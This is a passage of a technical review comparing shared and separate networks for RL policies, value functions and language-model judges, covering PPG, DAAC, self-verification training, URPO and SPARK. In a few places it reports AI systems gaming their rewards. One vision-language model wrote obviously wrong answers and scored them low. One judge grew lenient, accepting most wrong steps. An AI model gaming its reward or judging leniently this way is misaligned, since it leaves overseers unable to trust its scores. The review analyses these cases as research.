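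Less interference is only one possible reason for the gain, because PPG also trains the value function more. PPO works best with three passes over each batch of data. In PPG, one pass is nearly always enough for the policy, while more passes over the value targets help up to about six. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO needs its extra passes to train the value function. A shared network with a single combined loss has to give both roles the same number of passes, which is a disadvantage of sharing even if their gradients never conflict.

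Cobbe and colleagues found that running PPG's auxiliary phase too often hurt performance. They conjecture that it disrupted the policy. They also built a single-network version of PPG, in which the value gradient stopped at the last shared layer during the policy phase and reached the whole trunk only during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version, so the doubled number of weights explains little of PPG's gain, and sharing weights does little harm if the value gradient is applied at the right times. But this version kept the extra value training, so it is still unclear how much of the gain comes from reduced interference.

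### Replacing the value with the advantage

PPG still trains the policy network to predict value, so that network can learn features that identify levels. Raileanu and Fergus avoided this in Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC). A separate network predicts value, and the policy network has an extra output that predicts the advantage of an action. The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour from the same position, so the number of steps left in the level should affect it less than it affects value. Predicting the advantage still gives the trunk a denser gradient than the policy term alone.

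A second version, IDAAC, adds an adversary, a small network trained to predict which of two observations came first in an episode. The policy is trained to produce features from which the adversary can't predict the order, so they are less likely to encode how much of the level is left.

| Average score (PPO = 100) | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
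| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The results fit the theory. PPG did better on levels it had seen, DAAC did better on the full range, and the adversary added little. But the size of DAAC's lead comes from two games, BigFish (17.8 to PPG's 11.2) and Plunder (20.7 to 14.3). Averaged over the other 14 games, both methods scored about 1.30 times as much as PPO. DAAC scored higher than PPG in 11 of the 16 games, but usually by a small margin.

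The most informative test changed only what the policy network's extra output predicted. When it predicted the value instead of the advantage, the agent did worse on new levels, even though a separate network still supplied the value estimates. The content of the value gradient therefore seems to matter, whether or not the main critic shares the trunk. But this agent also did worse on the training levels, which overfitting alone wouldn't explain.

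Raileanu and Fergus also trained shared PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. The agents trained on more levels played new levels better but predicted values less accurately, and Raileanu and Fergus interpret this as a trade-off between the two. This is weaker evidence, because the number of levels could cause both changes. With 10,000 levels, a network has more trouble memorizing how long each one lasts, and it sees more varied situations.

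### Separate networks on simulated robots

In the largest comparison, separate policy and value networks did better than a shared network on four of five simulated-robot tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained over 250,000 agents on these tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. To compare network designs, they drew 4,000 random combinations of settings per task and trained three agents with each. They judged each design by the 95th percentile of scores, which is roughly what a developer could expect after trying 20 random combinations.

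This may be partly because the two roles need networks of different sizes. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the best policies had 16 to 32 units per layer and the best value functions had 256. Extra width never seemed to hurt the value function, but the wrong width could badly hurt the policy. A fully shared trunk has to use the same width for both. The shared agents also had random values of $c_1$, some of them extreme, so the comparison partly measures how easy each design is to tune.

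These results are consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen experiment, in which separate networks failed. The robot tasks supply joint positions and speeds directly, so the policy doesn't have to learn vision and loses little without the value function's gradient. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that sharing matters most when the input is complex, as with images.

### What each network learns when separated

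Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, PPG and a close variant of PPG on Procgen, with shared and with separate trunks, and measured what information the networks' features contained at the end of training. They used mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ and is zero if the two are unrelated. They estimated it from 4,096 time steps per agent, using the distances between nearby data points.

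If $Z$ stands for the features at one step and $Z'$ for those at the next, the four quantities were:

- $I(Z;L)$, how well the features identify the training level.
- $I(Z;V)$, how well they predict the return the agent went on to receive.
- $I((Z,Z');A)$, how well two consecutive sets of features reveal the action taken between them.
- $I(Z;Z')$, how well the features distinguish consecutive moments from unrelated ones.

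The table gives the change in each for PPO, relative to the shared trunk.

| Information about | Policy's own trunk | Value function's own trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Training level | −20% | +35% |
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Consecutive moments | −96% | +324% |

Most of this matches the assembly-line example. The policy's features became more informative about actions and less informative about which level the agent was in. They also lost nearly all information about what follows what, just as knowing that one part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is. The value function's features changed in the opposite direction on all three measures, so the shared trunk had been a compromise between the two.

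Garcin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the policy's average return can drop between the training levels and the full range of levels:

$$\text{drop} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the policy's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. Features with less information about the level therefore guarantee a smaller worst-case drop. The bound does not imply that more level information always hurts, and PPG is a counterexample. Its policy network kept 75.5% of the level information available in the agent's observations, compared with 52.3% for separated PPO, yet it performed very well.

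Garcin and colleagues suggest that information about value has a useful part, which holds across levels (being near the goal is good, for example), and a harmful part, which depends on recognizing a particular level. PPG's auxiliary phase draws on 32 batches of experience at once. When they varied this amount, the policy's value information and its performance rose only with large, varied batches, while the extra level information came mainly from the additional updates. This helps reconcile PPG with DAAC, because it suggests that teaching a policy to predict value can help if the data are varied enough to favour the part that generalizes.

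Garcin and colleagues' separated PPO beat shared PPO even when the shared network had four times as many weights, so extra capacity can't explain the gain. This seems to conflict with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that PPO on Procgen needs a shared network. The training schedule is a likely reason for the difference. Garcin and colleagues trained the separated policy for one pass over each batch and its value function for nine, whereas they trained the shared network for three passes on both objectives. DAAC used the same schedule as separated PPO, and adding DAAC's advantage prediction to separated PPO made no noticeable difference in their experiments. The schedule may therefore have contributed more to DAAC's success than the advantage output did. The comparison between shared and separated PPO also mixes the effect of sharing with that of extra value training.

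### The critic's influence on the data

Surprisingly, the table shows that the policy's features held 37% more information about return after separation, even though they were no longer trained to predict it. The only remaining link between the two networks was the advantage estimate, which the value function helps compute.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The advantage estimates might have trained the policy network to extract value information more efficiently, or they might have led the agent into situations where the observations contained more of it. The researchers distinguished between these by dividing the information in the features by the information in the observations. The policy's features captured 89.3% of the available value information with a shared trunk and 90.1% with separate ones, which is not a significant difference. The observations had become more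 informative, so the researchers concluded that the critic had changed which data the agent collected.

Separated PPO also learned a better policy, which might have reached more informative situations without any such influence. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Garcin and colleagues trained the critic alone on an extra objective, MICo, which arranges its features so that distances between them reflect differences in value. In most cases, the agent's observations then contained more information about value, even though the agent tended to perform worse.

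The critic can have this influence because PPO uses it as a stand-in for future rewards as well as a baseline. The usual estimator, as Schulman and colleagues write it, is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots,\qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With the Procgen settings of $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on later terms halves about every 13 steps. More distant rewards affect the update mainly through the value function's predictions, so errors in those predictions can bias the policy.

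### From value functions to language-model judges

A value function learns from the returns the agent receives. If it predicts 9 and the agent receives a return of 4, the next update lowers the prediction. When a language model scores its own answers, its score is the reward, so nothing corrects the score unless someone supplies an external standard.

Another difference is that a good value function has to change as the policy improves, because the same position then leads to higher returns. The correctness of a fixed answer doesn't depend on the policy's skill, so an accurate judge has no such reason to change.

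The conflict between policy and value losses in PPO carries over only to systems that also train the judge. The later rounds of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding procedure do not train it, so the conflict does not arise there. It could arise in DeepSeek-V4, where alternating training phases like PPG's could in principle help.

The problem of level-specific features probably carries over only in part to language models. GRPO and DPO compare answers to the same question, so a judge used for ranking is closer to estimating an advantage than a value, and the question's difficulty largely cancels out. A verifier that learns from "correct" and "incorrect" labels is more exposed to the problem, because it can reduce its loss by recognizing hard questions and expecting wrong answers to them, much as a value function can recognize long levels. It is unclear whether this would harm the model's answers,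 since the Procgen agents had at most a few million weights and a language model has billions.

The main benefit of sharing may also be smaller for pretrained language models. Procgen agents need the value function's dense gradient because they learn visual features from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model starts reinforcement learning with rich features. The poor results of separate networks in Procgen are therefore little reason to expect a separate judge to fail.

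The critic's influence on the data should carry over most strongly to a policy trained with a judge. Even with its own weights, a value function affected which situations the agent visited, though it only adjusted a reward that came from the game. A judge supplies the whole reward, so it has much more influence over which answers the policy learns to produce, and separate weights do not remove that influence.

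## Does learning to judge help or hurt answering, and the reverse?

Researchers can use an answer key to reward a language model either for solving a problem or for correctly judging whether a proposed solution is right. This avoids the errors a model picks up when it learns from its own verdicts, so any effect of one skill on the other is easier to see. In such experiments, learning to judge has mostly helped answering, while learning to answer has had mixed effects on judging.

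### Training only the judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran the most direct test. They took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained copies of each on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps of GRPO. One copy earned rewards for correct answers. Another earned rewards only for correct judgments, and each of its training steps had four parts:

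1. The current model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a rule compares them with the answer key.
2. The pipeline discards malformed or very long answers, along with any problem on which all the answers are wrong.
3. From the rest, it picks 128 answers to varied problems, half of them correct and half incorrect.
4. The model judges these answers and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.

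Chen and colleagues then tested how well every copy answered problems from six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. The table also includes three ways of training both skills.

| Average answering accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first, then answering | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
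| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Training only on judging worked about as well as training only on answering. The smallest model did better on all six benchmarks when trained on judging. The largest did better on three, about the same on one, and clearly worse on AMC and AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems.

One likely reason is that judging a mathematical answer partly requires solving the problem. In the paper's notation, the judge receives the problem and the proposed solution but not the reasoning trace behind it, so it has to redo much of the reasoning. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct verdict, and that reasoning is also useful for answering.

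Chen and colleagues emphasize a different benefit, that the model gets better at catching its own mistakes. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert errors, and asked each model to continue. The judge-trained model reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the answer-trained model improved only slightly. Both explanations could be true.

Matching answer training is impressive only if answer training itself helped much, though, and the paper's main accuracy tables leave out the untrained models. A separate test scored the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the most common of its 32 answers to each problem. On the MATH500 benchmark, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after answer training and 55.2% after judge training. On AIME 2025, answer training lowered the score from 3.3% to zero, a difference of one problem out of 30. At this size,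 then, answer training may have been easy to match because it helped little.

The judge-trained models also wrote shorter answers. At 7 billion parameters, their answers averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the answer-trained model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better self-checking, which they say reduces redundant checks. The difference could also arise because answer training made answers longer and judge training did not. The limit of 10,240 tokens may have lowered the answer-trained model's accuracy by cutting off some answers, since its answers to AIME 2024 averaged about 7,000 tokens.

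In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in much smaller models. They trained networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch to multiply integers or solve Sudoku puzzles step by step. A later training stage taught the models to judge individual steps, using labels from a rule-based checker. They then tested the models with judging switched off, so any gain had to come from better answering. In 9 of 12 cases, judge training raised accuracy on at least one level of difficulty and lowered it on none.

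The largest gain was in the smallest multiplication model, whose accuracy on easy problems rose from 23.6% to 95.8%. Extra practice on the original worked examples, which were repeated in the judging stage, can't explain this gain, because a second version with the same repeated examples scored 22.0%. That version learned to label each part of a step instead of giving one overall verdict. Yu, Xia and colleagues suggest that the single verdict is harder to learn and so forces the network to form better internal representations. Giving that verdict on a multiplication step requires working out whether two expressions are equal, which is much of what the network needs for multiplying. The 16-million-parameter multiplication model, which already scored 99.2% on easy problems, didn't benefit.

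### Training only the answers

Chen and colleagues conclude that improving a model's answers does not bring a corresponding improvement in its judging, but their results are less clear-cut. They had each model judge the same solutions, written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Judging accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| After answer training | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
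| After judge training | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

Answer training changed judging accuracy by +0.4 points in the smallest model, −4.6 in the middle one and +4.4 in the largest, where the gain was 87% of what judge training produced. The average change is close to zero, but only the smallest model's result is consistent with no transfer. Transfer might depend on model size, or the differences might be noise, since Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary across random seeds. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of judging, because when most solutions are correct, a model can score higher just by accepting more of them.

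*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) studies the same question for training in several subjects. It starts from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applies reinforcement learning to mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, separately and all together. It also combines the separately trained models into one. None of this training rewarded judging. Each model then judged its own answers, seeing only the final answer in outcome judging and the full reasoning as well in step-by-step judging.

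Across the trained models, answering ability correlated at 0.63 with outcome judging and at −0.53 with step-by-step judging. The paper concludes that outcome judging improves naturally as models learn to answer, while step-by-step judging can get worse.

These correlations are weak evidence. They can be roughly reproduced from the published scores of nine models, and with so few points the 95% interval around each one includes zero. The nine models are not independent either, because some are combinations of others. The negative correlation depends mostly on two of them:

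- The model trained on all five subjects at once answered very well, but its step-by-step judging score was 58.1, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning.
- The model trained only on tool use answered less well than most, but it had the best step-by-step judging score, 91.1.

Without the first model the correlation weakens to about −0.35, and without both it is about −0.16. The finding that the kind of answer training matters is therefore more informative than the correlation. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that tool use teaches a model to monitor a process, because the model has to keep checking the results of its actions.

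The positive correlation may be partly an artefact, because each model judged its own answers. A judge that accepts every answer scores 60% if 60% of the answers are correct and 80% if 80% are. Better answering could therefore raise the judging score without any improvement in judging. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having all the models judge the same solutions.

The collapse in the five-subject model is also hard to explain. It was worst on instruction following, where the step-by-step judging score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, judges in this area tend to accept answers whose reasoning states the right plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, even when the final text doesn't follow it. But this model followed about 94% of the instructions. If the judging score is the share of correct verdicts, wrongly accepting bad answers could have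 lowered it by only about 6 points. Most of the errors would then have to be rejections of good answers or failures to give a usable verdict.

*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a solver that works through problems containing images with a verifier that comments on each step. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model as the solver, then used copies saved at successive points in its training as the verifier. The table gives the solver's final accuracy with each copy as verifier.

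| Verifier | MathVerse (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at step 0 | 49.6 | 69.6 |
| Policy at step 60 | 46.9 | 66.1 |
| Policy at step 120 | 49.5 | 68.9 |
| Policy at step 180 | 48.6 | 65.7 |
| Policy at step 240 | 49.4 | 67.2 |
| Model trained as a verifier | 51.1 | 72.1 |

Becoming a better solver did not make the model a more useful verifier, although the step-240 copy was slightly better than the original, by 1.4 and 0.4 points, on the two parts of a third benchmark, MathVista. Sun and colleagues conclude that verification is a separate ability that needs its own training. But the experiment measures judging only indirectly, because the solver's accuracy also depends on how clearly the verifier explains a mistake and how well the solver uses the advice.

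*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models which solve problems more accurately generally also judge solutions more accurately. But these models also differ in size, training data and other ways, so the correlation doesn't mean that training a given model to answer will improve its judging. The same study found that models gained little from checking their own answers, and that checking helped less when the solver and the judge tended to produce similar solutions. A plausible reason is that a misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer.

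### When only the final answer earns a reward

Some models judge their own steps while solving a problem and retry the steps they reject. Rewarding these models when their final answer matches the answer key changes both how they solve problems and how they judge steps, but it doesn't directly reward accurate judgments.

Yu, Xia and colleagues applied GRPO to their small networks after the judging stage, then measured how often the judge rejected correct steps (false rejections) and accepted wrong ones (false acceptances). In 25 cases, false rejections fell by more than 5 percentage points. In 20 of these, false acceptances rose, so the judge had become more lenient, not necessarily more accurate.

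The 4-million-parameter multiplication model is a striking example. On hard problems within its training range, GRPO changed its performance as follows:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 62.2% | 77.0% |
| Proposed steps correct | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| False rejections | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| False acceptances | 2.4% | 55.5% |

The model answered better even though its judge had become much worse at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. The judge's two error rates added up to 26% before training and 57% after. Random guessing would give 100%. Part of the increase could be because each judge evaluated its own model's steps, and a better policy may make subtler mistakes.

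The cost of retrying explains why training favours leniency. If a problem needs $n$ accepted steps, the expected number of attempts is

$$\bar T = \frac{n}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+},$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that a proposed step is correct, $e_-$ is the false rejection rate and $e_+$ is the false acceptance rate. The denominator is the probability that the judge accepts a given attempt. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are correct and the judge accepts 10% of the wrong ones. With a false rejection rate of 40%, the judge accepts half of all attempts, so a 20-step problem takes 40 attempts on average. With a rate of 10% it takes about 27. A judge that accepts everything needs only 20.

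Accepting wrong steps lowers accuracy, but so does running out of attempts, and training limits the number of attempts. As the policy improves, fewer of its steps are wrong, so leniency lowers accuracy less. Yu, Xia and colleagues say a shift towards acceptance is also easy to learn, because it may require changing only a few weights in the output layer.

They tested this explanation by replacing the model's verdicts with those of a rule-based checker with added random errors. The model could choose whether to request a verdict at each step. With 10% false rejections, it requested one at 59.8% of steps after 25 rounds of training. With 40%, it stopped requesting them altogether. The false acceptance rate was 10% in both runs, so the higher false rejection rate was enough to make the policy stop requesting verdicts.

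This kind of damage comes from how the final-answer reward assigns credit. It can occur without gradient conflict because there is only one objective. Chen and colleagues' training gave the judge no such incentive, since it rewarded the judge only for matching the correct label, and half of the answers it judged were wrong.

### Training both skills

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of combining training on answering and judging. The mixed version trained on both in every step. The staged version trained on judging for 400 steps, then on answering for 600. The alternating version ran some answering steps, then a judging phase that used the answers just produced, and repeated this throughout training.

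At 7 billion parameters, mixing scored 37.2, answer training alone scored 38.9, and alternating scored 40.3. There are several reasons to doubt that gradient conflict explains these results, although the scores suggest it and Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to separating the two objectives.

Alternating between training on answering and training on judging doesn't remove a conflict between their gradients. If $g_p$ and $g_j$ are the gradients for answering and judging, a small step on each in turn moves the shared weights by about $-\eta(g_p+g_j)$, the same as a single step on their sum. To first order, therefore, a conflict should hurt mixed and alternating training equally. Any difference has to come from something else, such as curvature, the amount of training each skill receives, or the optimizer. For example, if the size of each update is limited, the larger gradient can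 dominate a mixed step, whereas separate phases give each objective full-sized updates. This would be an imbalance in gradient size, which could occur even if the gradients didn't point in opposing directions.

Mixing the two objectives improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.9 points over answer training, made no difference to the 3-billion one and hurt only the largest. This is also the reverse of what competition for capacity would predict, since small networks should have the most trouble serving two objectives.

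The gap at 7 billion parameters also comes mostly from two benchmarks. Alternating beat mixing by 8.8 points on AMC and 7.9 on AIME 2025, which together account for about 90% of the difference in the averages. On the other four, the average gap was less than half a point, and mixing did better on two. No runs were repeated, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is chance.

The data-balancing step could matter as well, because a judging batch needs equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from varied problems. The alternating version can assemble such a batch more easily because it can draw on answers from several steps. Balancing also affects the comparison between judge training and answer training. The judging pipeline discards problems on which every answer is wrong. In answer training, these problems take up part of the batch, but the model learns nothing from them because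 GRPO uses only differences between scores. Judge training may therefore get more information from each step, but it also requires more computation, since the model has to write the answers before it can judge them.

These results suggest that any gradient conflict is manageable, though they don't establish that it exists. The alternating version had the best average at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and came within 0.1 points of the best at 3 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the staged version nearly matched full answer training with 600 steps of answering instead of 1,000.

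Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *V1* that joint training can help. They trained one model to write computer programs and to compare pairs of its own solutions, using rewards that a program can check. In the best case, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt was 8.7% higher than with standard reinforcement learning. When the model had to choose among several of its own solutions, training it to compare them gave 7 to 9% better results than training it to score them individually.

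Joint training can still fail if the reward is badly designed. For example, the vision-language model that earned one combined reward for its answer and its score learned to write obviously wrong answers and score them low. Accurate external labels don't prevent this, because the policy controls which answers the judge has to score.

### Can a model learn to judge without learning to answer?

These experiments leave open whether the two skills have to be connected. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can learn to judge perfectly while remaining almost unable to answer. Their theorem is about DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which compares the policy's probabilities with a reference model's. The two skills can separate here even though the same probabilities define both the judgments and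 the answers.

They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. The theorem states that the implicit reward can meet this standard even if, for every prompt $x$,

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

The proof constructs a suitable model. One construction that works multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect ones unchanged, and divides everything by the new total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The division affects all answers equally, so it cancels when two rewards are compared, and every correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ more than every incorrect one. The total is at least 1, so the probability of answering correctly grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

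With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this factor is about 7.4. If the reference model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, the new model has a chance of about seven in a billion. It ranks every pair of correct and incorrect answers properly because the reward measures how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference. But it would almost never produce a correct answer, because the probability itself is still tiny.

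The theorem shows only that such a model is possible, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training can produce one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The model's implicit reward ranked valid routes above invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples. When asked to produce routes, the model generated no valid ones, even for the graphs in its training data.

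A model can also answer well but misjudge some answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one incorrect answer, C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. If training raises A to 98% and leaves B at 0.5% and C at 1.5%, the model answers correctly 98.5% of the time, but its implicit reward ranks the incorrect C above the correct B.

A model that judges in response to a prompt can separate the two skills even more easily, because its judging and answering have different inputs and outputs. It could in principle answer every question correctly and still reply "Yes" to every judging prompt. Sharing weights doesn't force the two skills to improve or decline together, so the transfer that Chen and colleagues found must depend on the task and the training.

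The results may differ because some judging tasks require more solving than others. To check a Hamiltonian cycle, a model only needs to confirm that each connection in the route exists, which teaches it little about finding one. To check the final answer to a mathematics problem, it may have to solve the problem again. If this explanation is right, judge training should improve answering less when the judge receives a complete solution it can check line by line.

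## Is one shared model worse than two separate ones?

Comparing one shared network with two separate ones measures only the net effect of interference and transfer. Separate networks can't interfere with each other, but neither can benefit from what the other learns. If the shared model scores 3 points higher, interference might have had no effect, or it might have lowered the score by 2 points while transfer raised it by 5. The experimenter also has to decide what to hold equal. If each separate network is as large as the shared one, the pair has twice as many weights, but a network trained only on examples for its own role sees only part of the data.

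Sharing can also be partial. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training several language-model roles together, supports one model for all roles, one for each group of related roles, or one for each role. The last option uses more memory and computation. Developers can instead share one large network and add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each role.

### Sharing, adapters and frozen judges

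Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, compared several of these options. They trained Qwen3.5-2B to judge whether a caption matches an image, using one network with three prompts:

1. The mutator takes a correct caption and changes one detail, such as the number of divers in a photograph.
2. The verifier judges the altered caption and explains any mismatch.
3. The repairer uses that explanation to correct the caption, and the verifier judges the result.

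Only the mutator and the repairer earn rewards, so the verifier can improve only through weights it shares with them.

| Version | Compositional tests | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.22 | 58.77 |
| All roles share every weight | 86.85 | 61.03 |
| Shared network with an adapter per role | 86.41 | 60.78 |
| Frozen copy of the original model as verifier | 85.12 | 59.81 |
| Frozen outside model as verifier | 86.07 | 60.54 |

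The compositional tests check whether a model detects small errors in objects, attributes and relations. All the trained versions started from the same model and used the same 48,000 image–caption pairs and optimization budget, but their GPU time differed.

The adapters made little difference. Three runs of the fully shared version averaged 86.73, with a standard deviation of 0.27. If the adapter version varies as much, a gap of 0.44 could easily be chance. The adapter version was also only partly separate, because its verifier could hardly have improved unless some shared weights were still training.

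The gap of 1.73 between full sharing and the frozen copy is too large to dismiss in this way, but it is weak evidence about whether one network can fill both roles. The frozen copy supplied the rewards, while the tests presumably measured the network in training, because the frozen copy itself would have scored 83.22. The comparison is therefore between live and frozen rewards. The outside verifier was also frozen but recovered more than half of the loss, so the judge's quality mattered as well as whether it kept learning.

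Sharing worked here even though the other two roles could earn more from a lenient verifier. The verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of captions with outside labels rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. The mutator earned 1 point if the verifier accepted the altered caption and 0.5 if it rejected the repaired one. The repairer earned 0.8 if the verifier accepted the repair and 0.7 if the two verdicts differed. Leaving aside penalties for large edits, a verifier that accepted everything would give the two roles a total of 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 if it rejected only the altered caption. One safeguard is that training used only differences between rewards for the same image, so a verifier that accepted everything would have given the other roles almost no training signal.

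The shared model's score did fall on ViVerBench, another test of visual verification, from 55.2 to an average of 53.1 over three runs. It is unclear whether sharing caused the drop, because there is no score for separate networks on that test.

### Replacing the separate reward model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced SELF-JUDGE, an early single-model design, in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*. They treated choosing the better of two answers as one more instruction to follow, and added examples of it to supervised training. The resulting model judged new answers from a policy that started from the same weights, so the method needed no separate reward model. SELF-JUDGE outperformed the baselines on preference benchmarks, and letting the model pick the best of its own answers improved the results further.

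Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, moved both skills into reinforcement learning. A single GRPO run trains one model on three kinds of data:

- **Mathematics and coding problems.** A rule checks the answers.
- **Preference data.** The model scores several existing answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the labelled one. The reward is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. With four answers there are six pairs, so one mistake gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.
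- **Open-ended instructions.** The model writes eight answers and scores them all in one judging prompt. Those scores become the rewards.

The open-ended instructions enter only after 100 steps, so the judge learns from labels before its own scores count.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the preference data, froze it, and used it to train a policy on the other two kinds of data. The table shows results with their stronger reward model, which, like URPO's judge, writes out its scores. AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge how well a model follows instructions.

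| Starting model | AlpacaEval: separate | AlpacaEval: URPO | Mathematics: separate | Mathematics: URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised training | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (a version with extra reasoning training) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

URPO did better at following instructions from every starting point. In mathematics, it had a clear lead only in the first row.

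URPO also produced a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better answer. But this score came from a run without open-ended instructions, so the model never used its own scores as rewards. The same run scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, so no single model achieved both headline results. Another run, trained on preference data and instructions but no mathematics or coding, did use its own scores as rewards. It scored 84.7 on RewardBench and 43.1 on AlpacaEval, slightly better than the separate pipeline on both, but its mathematics average was only 28.6.

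The separate pipeline had twice as many weights, since it used two 7-billion-parameter models, but its reward model was trained only on preference data, which was not used to train its policy. Lu and colleagues attribute URPO's better judging to the reasoning problems, and suggest adding such problems when training a standalone reward model. Using the model that scored 85.15 as a frozen judge for a second network would have been a better test of whether sharing weights helps.

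*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reuses a model's answers to train the same model as a judge. The model writes several answers to a mathematics question, which are marked against an answer key. The marked answers become exercises in which the model decides whether an answer is correct, chooses the better of two, or fixes a wrong one. During training, the policy's reward always comes from the answer key, never from the model's own judgments.

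SPARK compares its method with a separate reward model only on GPU use, estimating that the separate model roughly doubles it. The closest performance comparison is with models trained for a single role, which amounts to using two separate networks. The table gives averages over several benchmarks.

| Training | Vision-language 7B: answering | Vision-language 7B: judging | Text-only 7B: answering | Text-only 7B: judging |
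|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| Both, plain GRPO | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

With plain GRPO, the model trained on both roles outperformed each specialist in that specialist's role. In the text-only case, however, the judging specialist was a weak baseline, because training had made it a worse judge than the original model.

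SPARK's lead over the specialists has other possible causes. SPARK adds training in fixing wrong answers, and its answering score for the vision-language model appears to include a chance to revise answers at test time. Giving the answering specialist the same chance raised its score from 55.2 to 56.6, which would narrow SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2.

### Roles that work together

Sharing also did better in experiments with other pairs of roles, but these are weaker evidence about a policy and its judge. In *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a web-search agent in which a planner decides what to search for next and a synthesizer adds the results to a running summary. After supervised training of Qwen3-8B, one shared model averaged 44.1 on five search benchmarks, compared with 40.6 for two separate models.

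Wu and colleagues say their comparison uses the same total parameter budget, but the separate version had two 8-billion-parameter models, twice the weights of the shared one. Each separate model trained on less data, however, because it saw only its own role's half of about 87,000 examples, which Wu and colleagues call a handicap. The shared model scored higher on all five benchmarks, but its largest leads, 6.0 and 4.1 points, were on sets of about 100 questions. On the largest set, with 1,266 questions, it led by 2.5 points.

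How the rewards were compared mattered just as much in the reinforcement learning stage that followed. Each output's reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a quality score for that role. The shared model averaged 50.7 when Wu and colleagues compared each output only with others from the same role, and 47.2 when they pooled both roles. If one role usually gets higher scores, pooling can leave most of the other role's outputs below the joint average, and training then makes even the good ones less likely. This harm comes from how rewards are converted into advantages, so it can be avoided without separate weights.

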